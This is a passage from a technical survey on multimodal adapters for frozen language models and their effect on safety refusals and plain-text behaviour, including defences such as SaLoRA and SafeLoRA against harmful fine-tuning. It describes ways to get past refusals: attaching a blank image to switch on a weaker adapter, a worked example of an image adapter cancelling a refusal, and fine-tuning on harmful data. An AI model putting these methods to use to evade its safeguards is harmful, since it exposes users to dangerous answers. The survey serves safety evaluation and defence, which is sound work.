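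The results were strong for early 2025. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, the model averaged 72.0 on 15 tests with images and video, compared with 73.3 for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On a public collection of English speech tests, it got 6.14% of words wrong, down from 6.50% for the previous best system. Microsoft says freezing the decoder reduces performance only slightly compared with retraining it, but the comparisons are with other developers' models, not with a retrained Phi-4-Mini.

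Microsoft also says that performance on plain text is unchanged. This follows from the design if both adapters are off. But the only text tests that Microsoft reports for both models are about safety, and their results differ:

| Text-only test | Phi-4-Mini | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in answers, English | 3.75% | 4% |
| The same, with known jailbreaks added | 1.25% | 2.25% |
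| Harmful content, average of eight languages | 3.91% | 5.06% |
| Harmful XSTest requests refused | 93.5% | 92% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 20.8% | 26.4% |

Each gap is small enough to be chance if the models sampled their answers at random. However, Phi-4-Multimodal produced more harmful content in all seven languages other than English, so chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. The tests may have used different versions of the text model or different settings, or an adapter may have been on by mistake. Microsoft doesn't explain the differences. Researchers could find out whether both models run the same computation by giving them the same prompts, always taking the most likely next token and comparing the outputs.

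#### Safety with speech and images

When the adapters are on, the guarantee no longer applies, and safety depends on training. Microsoft converted its text safety data into synthetic speech and included it in the speech training. In tests with spoken prompts, 3.25% of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers contained harmful content, about the same as for typed prompts. GPT-4o's rate on spoken prompts was 1%. The training data contained no sounds other than voices and no attacks designed for audio.

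For images, the report gives safety scores from 0 to 10, where higher is safer. Phi-4-Multimodal scored 8.91 on VLGuard and 6.39 on RTVLM, another public test. Microsoft's previous vision model, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 9.10 and 5.44. The text scores use a different scale, so these results don't show whether adding an image weakens refusals. Human testers also found Phi-4-Multimodal easier to push into undesirable answers by persuading it or manipulating the context.

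Speech also created a risk that a text model can't have. Microsoft tested whether Phi-4-Multimodal would infer personal attributes, such as medical conditions or country of origin, from a speaker's voice, which it ideally should not do. It did so on 27% of the test prompts, and on 0.4% when given a system prompt. A comparison with the original text model could not have revealed this problem, so testing a new modality has to cover new risks as well as lost refusals.

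Spoken questions about images are another gap, as Microsoft's report has no safety results for them. To handle these questions, Microsoft trained the vision adapter further and kept the audio encoder and projector frozen. This suggests that the speech adapter is off in this mode. If so, any safety training it contains has no effect.

Switching the adapter on or off for each request also lets the user choose which version of the model answers. If an image adapter makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, anyone can turn it on by attaching a blank picture to a text request. Speech systems can avoid this by doing what Granite-speech does, which is to transcribe with the adapter on and answer from the transcript with it off. However, this loses information such as the speaker's tone.

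### Switching by token

A finer rule is to apply the adapter only at the positions of soft tokens. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM-XComposer2*, introduced this as *Partial LoRA*. If a frozen layer has weights $W$ and a constant offset $b$, it computes

$$\hat{x}_{\text{text}} = W x_{\text{text}} + b, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{image}} = W x_{\text{image}} + BA\,x_{\text{image}} + b$$

Dong and colleagues used rank 256 on all linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter decoder. The finished model beat GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, leading systems at the time, on six image tests. But they froze the decoder only in the first stage of training. In the second stage they trained it too, at a fifth of the normal learning rate and partly on text, so plain text no longer went through the original weights. The model scored 6.24 on a writing test, against GPT-4's 6.32, but they didn't compare it with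 the original decoder.

Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary LoRA with Partial LoRA more directly in *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multi-modal Generative Abilities*. They taught a text model to generate images, applying each method in turn to the attention projections. They measured image quality by FID, which is lower when generated images more closely resemble real ones.

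| Model | Average of nine text tests | MMLU | FID on MS-COCO images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.47 | 39.91 | – |
| Ordinary LoRA | 45.12 | 22.08 | 12.58 |
| Partial LoRA | 60.33 | 39.73 | 12.57 |

Partial LoRA prevented nearly all the decline in text performance without reducing image quality. The benefit may be unusually large, though. The model with ordinary LoRA scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, so its training may have gone badly. The decoder also had to produce image tokens, which is a different task from reading images.

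The design did not guarantee that text ability would survive either. The model is a mixture of experts, so the MLP in each layer is split into groups called experts, here 16 per layer, and a small router picks four of them for each token. Dutt and colleagues also trained the routers and experts, and text tokens pass through both. They found that image and text tokens mostly went to different experts in the first and last layers, which may explain why text ability survived, though the two kinds of token shared experts more in the middle layers.

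#### Does the adapter need to act on words?

One experiment suggests that Partial LoRA might lose some of the benefit of ordinary LoRA. *MokA* (Wei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) trained ordinary LoRA on all tokens, then applied it to only some of them at the first step of generation. The system did almost as well with LoRA on only the text tokens as with LoRA on all tokens, but noticeably worse with LoRA on only the image or sound tokens. Much of ordinary LoRA's effect therefore seems to come from changing how the model processes text tokens. But an adapter trained only on soft tokens could learn to work differently.

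Within a layer, an image token's query doesn't affect the text, so under Partial LoRA only an update to the image tokens' keys can directly change how much the question's tokens attend to the image. The UIPress adapter updates queries and values, so confining it to soft tokens would remove most of the direct effect of its query updates. Adapting keys and values instead would be more natural, although nobody seems to have tested this on compressed images.

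MokA itself takes a middle course. Each modality has its own matrix $A$, all modalities share $B$, and an attention step lets image or sound tokens draw on the text. For an image token $x^v$ and a text token $x^t$, the added terms are

$$B\left(A^v x^v + \text{Att}(A^v x^v, A^t X^t, A^t X^t)\right) \quad \text{and} \quad B A^t x^t$$

where $X^t$ holds all the text tokens. With Llama-2 and rank 4, MokA raised accuracy from 70.3% to 74.2% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. On a speech test, AIR-Bench, it raised the score from 31.8 to 39.6. Simply giving each modality its own adapter, the approach that Wei and colleagues attribute to Phi-4-Multimodal, also beat ordinary LoRA on both tests, with 72.2% and 35.1. Separating modalities can therefore help performance as well as limit side effects.

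The term $BA^t x^t$ still changes how the decoder processes words, so MokA preserves the model's behavior on plain text only if the whole adapter is off for text-only requests. Wei and colleagues don't test plain text or harmful requests in their main experiments. They did try a variant in which text tokens drew on images instead of the other way round, and it did slightly worse than the standard version. They suggest that altering the text representations may have harmed the model's language ability.

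### Switching by modality

Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, prove and test an exact guarantee. Their model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, doesn't write answers. It turns text, images and video into vectors for search, and a small change in those vectors could make them incompatible with an index that a company has already stored. The frozen model has 28 layers, and each new modality gets its own *pack* of adapters, one after every layer:

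$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + W^{\text{up}}\,\sigma\!\left(W^{\text{down}}\,\text{LN}(h)\right) & \text{if the modality is present} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and LN rescales the vector. These are bottleneck adapters, an older relative of LoRA that adds a small network to the layer's output instead of a low-rank update to its weights. When the gate is closed, the software returns the original vector without doing any adapter arithmetic, so the model performs its original operations in their original order, whatever the adapters have learned.

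The tests confirmed this. With an audio pack and a thermal-camera pack both loaded, the vectors for text, images and video were bit-for-bit identical to the original model's. Opening the thermal gate changed the output, so the packs weren't simply inactive.

The adapters also improved performance. The caption matching a sound was among the first ten search results 63.1% of the time with a projector alone and 66.5% with the audio pack. Two more pairs of runs showed gains of 4.6 and 5.4 points. The pack added 44 million parameters, but enlarging the projector had not helped in earlier experiments. For thermal images, the rate rose from 22.4% to about 78% in all three runs.

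Tonmoy and colleagues present their design as an alternative to LoRA, which they say changes the model's behaviour on text whether or not it is merged. That is true when the LoRA adapter is always on, but their proof depends only on the gate, so a LoRA adapter behind the same gate would have the same guarantee. They didn't train an ungated version of their design for comparison.

The guarantee also depends on the software opening the right gate. Audio is easy to detect, but a thermal image enters the model in the same format as an ordinary photograph, so the program calling the model has to specify which it is sending. If it sent an ordinary photograph to the thermal function, the photograph's vectors would be altered. The pack can also cause side effects within the new modality. The unmodified model recognised people in thermal images with 95.4% accuracy, but with the pack on, accuracy fell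 to between 91.8% and 94.3%.

### One mixed prompt, step by step

None of these designs guarantees how a model will respond to a prompt that mixes text with a new kind of input. For example, a user might write "These are in my garage", attach a photo of cleaning products and then ask which of them would make a poisonous gas.

With Partial LoRA and an ordinary causal mask, the first sentence, which comes before the photo, has the same vectors in every layer as it would without the photo. Switching by request or by modality does not guarantee this, because the adapter then acts on every token in the prompt, including the words before the photo.

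Next come the photo's soft tokens, which pass through the adapter in all three designs.

The question comes last. Partial LoRA processes its words with the original weights, but those words attend to the photo. If the adapter changes the values, the output of an attention head at word $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} w_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} w_{ij}\left(v_j + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_V A_V x_j\right)$$

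The second sum adds the adapter's update to the word's vector, so from the next layer on, the original weights receive a different input than they would with the adapter off.

A simplified example shows how Partial LoRA could remove a refusal without acting on any of the words. Suppose the decoder refuses when the vector at the last position before its answer has a component above 2 along the refusal direction. With the adapter off, the photo and question together give a component of 3, so the decoder refuses. Suppose also that this position gives 40% of its attention to the photo, and that the adapter lowers the photo's value vectors by 3 along the same direction. The component at the last position then falls by $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, to 1.8, and the decoder answers.

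A photo's side effects can continue after the question it came with. The model attends to the photo as it generates each word of the answer and as it processes any later message in the conversation, even one that is only text. The guarantee for plain text applies again only if the system removes the photo and recomputes the conversation without it.

Behaviour on mixed inputs still needs testing. A reasonable test would send the same harmful request alone, with a blank image, with an unrelated photo and with a relevant one, placing the request before the image in some runs and after it in others. Running each case with the adapter on and off would separate the adapter's effect from the image's.

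### Steering updates away from refusals

When an adapter has to stay on, the alternative is to limit what it can change. Safety data, data filtering, weight averaging and system prompts are meant to do this without directly restricting the adapter's update. SafeLoRA, SaLoRA and RefusalGuard estimate which directions matter for safety and use that estimate to restrict the update.

SafeLoRA, introduced in 2024, corrects an adapter after training. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of a base model from those of the chat model made from it. The difference roughly shows what safety training changed, although it also includes everything else the chat model learned. SafeLoRA projects the LoRA update onto the directions of this difference and replaces the update with the projection if the two differ too much. The method needs the weights of both models.

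SaLoRA adds its restriction before training. It uses examples of harmful requests to estimate the directions in each layer's output that matter for safety. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the restricted update is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,(I - UU^\top)BA$$

The factor $I - UU^\top$ removes the part of the update along those directions. Suppose a layer outputs $(1, 3)$, where only the second entry matters for refusal, and the plain LoRA update would add $(0.5, -2)$. The restricted update adds $(0.5, 0)$ instead, so the output becomes $(1.5, 3)$ and the second entry is unchanged.

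SafeLoRA keeps the part of an update that lies along its estimated safety-relevant directions, while SaLoRA removes the part that lies along its own. The two methods don't contradict each other, because they estimate these directions differently, but the difference shows that "safety-relevant direction" has no agreed meaning. Like SaLoRA, RefusalGuard steers updates away from directions that matter for safety.

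SaLoRA's protection is exact only within one layer and for the same input $x$. If an earlier layer changes $x$, the component along $U$ can change too. The estimate of $U$ may also miss directions that matter for images or speech if all the harmful examples are text.

#### How well SaLoRA worked

The survey of fine-tuning security tested SaLoRA on two small text models. The researchers trained them on 5,000 ordinary instructions, and then on a set of 5,000 examples, 250 of which were harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

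| Model and data | Before training | Plain LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmless | 82 | 95 | 99 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmless | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 5% harmful | 82 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B, 5% harmful | 100 | 6 | 12 |

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, SaLoRA preserved only a small part of the refusals when the training data was harmful. The paper concludes that SaLoRA preserves safety well in harmless training, but those runs are a weak test because plain LoRA did no real damage in them. The four-point difference for Llama in the harmless runs is four requests.

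The survey also includes a harder test with harmless data. The researchers retrained all the weights of the same two models in two rounds on ten everyday questions, with different answers in each round. Refusals fell from 74% to 6% in Llama and from 100% to 22% in Qwen. SaLoRA's results under this training would show more about its value to a developer with harmless data, but the survey doesn't report them.

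*Lisa*, a defence that alternates between two training states to maintain safety, also helped only partly. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were harmful, it cut the share of harmful outputs from 89% to 78.5% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 90% to 77.5% in Qwen3-4B, without lowering accuracy on the intended task.

These defences are further from the systems that read images and sound than the gated designs are:

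| Method | New inputs tested | Evidence on plain text | Harmful requests tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Images, speech | Unchanged by design, but safety scores differ | Text, speech, images with text |
| Partial LoRA, Dong and colleagues | Images | No comparison with the original | No |
| Partial LoRA, Dutt and colleagues | Image generation | Average falls by 0.14 points | No |
| Gated deep adapters | Audio, thermal images | Identical to the last bit | No, since the model writes no answers |
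| MokA | Images, audio, speech | None in the main experiments | None in the main experiments |
| SafeLoRA, SaLoRA, RefusalGuard | None | Text models only | Text only |

A developer could combine the two approaches, using a gate to protect plain text and a restricted update to limit damage on mixed inputs. There seem to be no results yet for this combination.

### Safety scores depend on capability

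A model can give few harmful answers because it refuses, or because it can't understand the request or answer it well. For a given set of harmful requests,

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{able})$$

Suppose a model can answer 90% of harmful typed requests and complies with 10% of those. Its harmful-answer rate is 9%. If it can answer only 45% of the same requests in spoken form but complies with 20% of those, the rate is still 9%, even though the model is twice as likely to comply with a spoken request that it can handle.

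If Phi-4-Multimodal understands speech less well than text, its similar rates of harmful content for the two don't show that it is equally willing to refuse both. There is some evidence that it does understand speech less well. Phi-4-Mini answered 67.3% of typed MMLU questions correctly, while Phi-4-Multimodal correctly answered 54.3% of spoken English questions from a version of the same test. The comparison is rough, because the typed test included five worked examples and the spoken one had none.

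The opposite mistake is to treat every rise in harmful answers as a sign of weakened refusals. A decoder that can't read text in pictures gives no harmful answers to instructions shown that way. Once training teaches it to read them, its harmful-answer rate may rise sharply even though its refusals haven't weakened.

Incoherent replies can distort safety scores in either direction. One of the retrained speech models described earlier answered some requests by repeating the word "in". A test that counts every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful would count these replies as harmful, while a classifier that checks for harmful content would count them as safe.

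A better test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and difficulty and present both in the same form. For speech, the test could also ask the model to repeat each request, and count refusals separately for those it repeated correctly. The harmless requests would show whether the model is still useful and whether it refuses too often. The test behind SaLoRA's 99% refusal rate did not report how often the models refused harmless requests or how well they had learned the new task.
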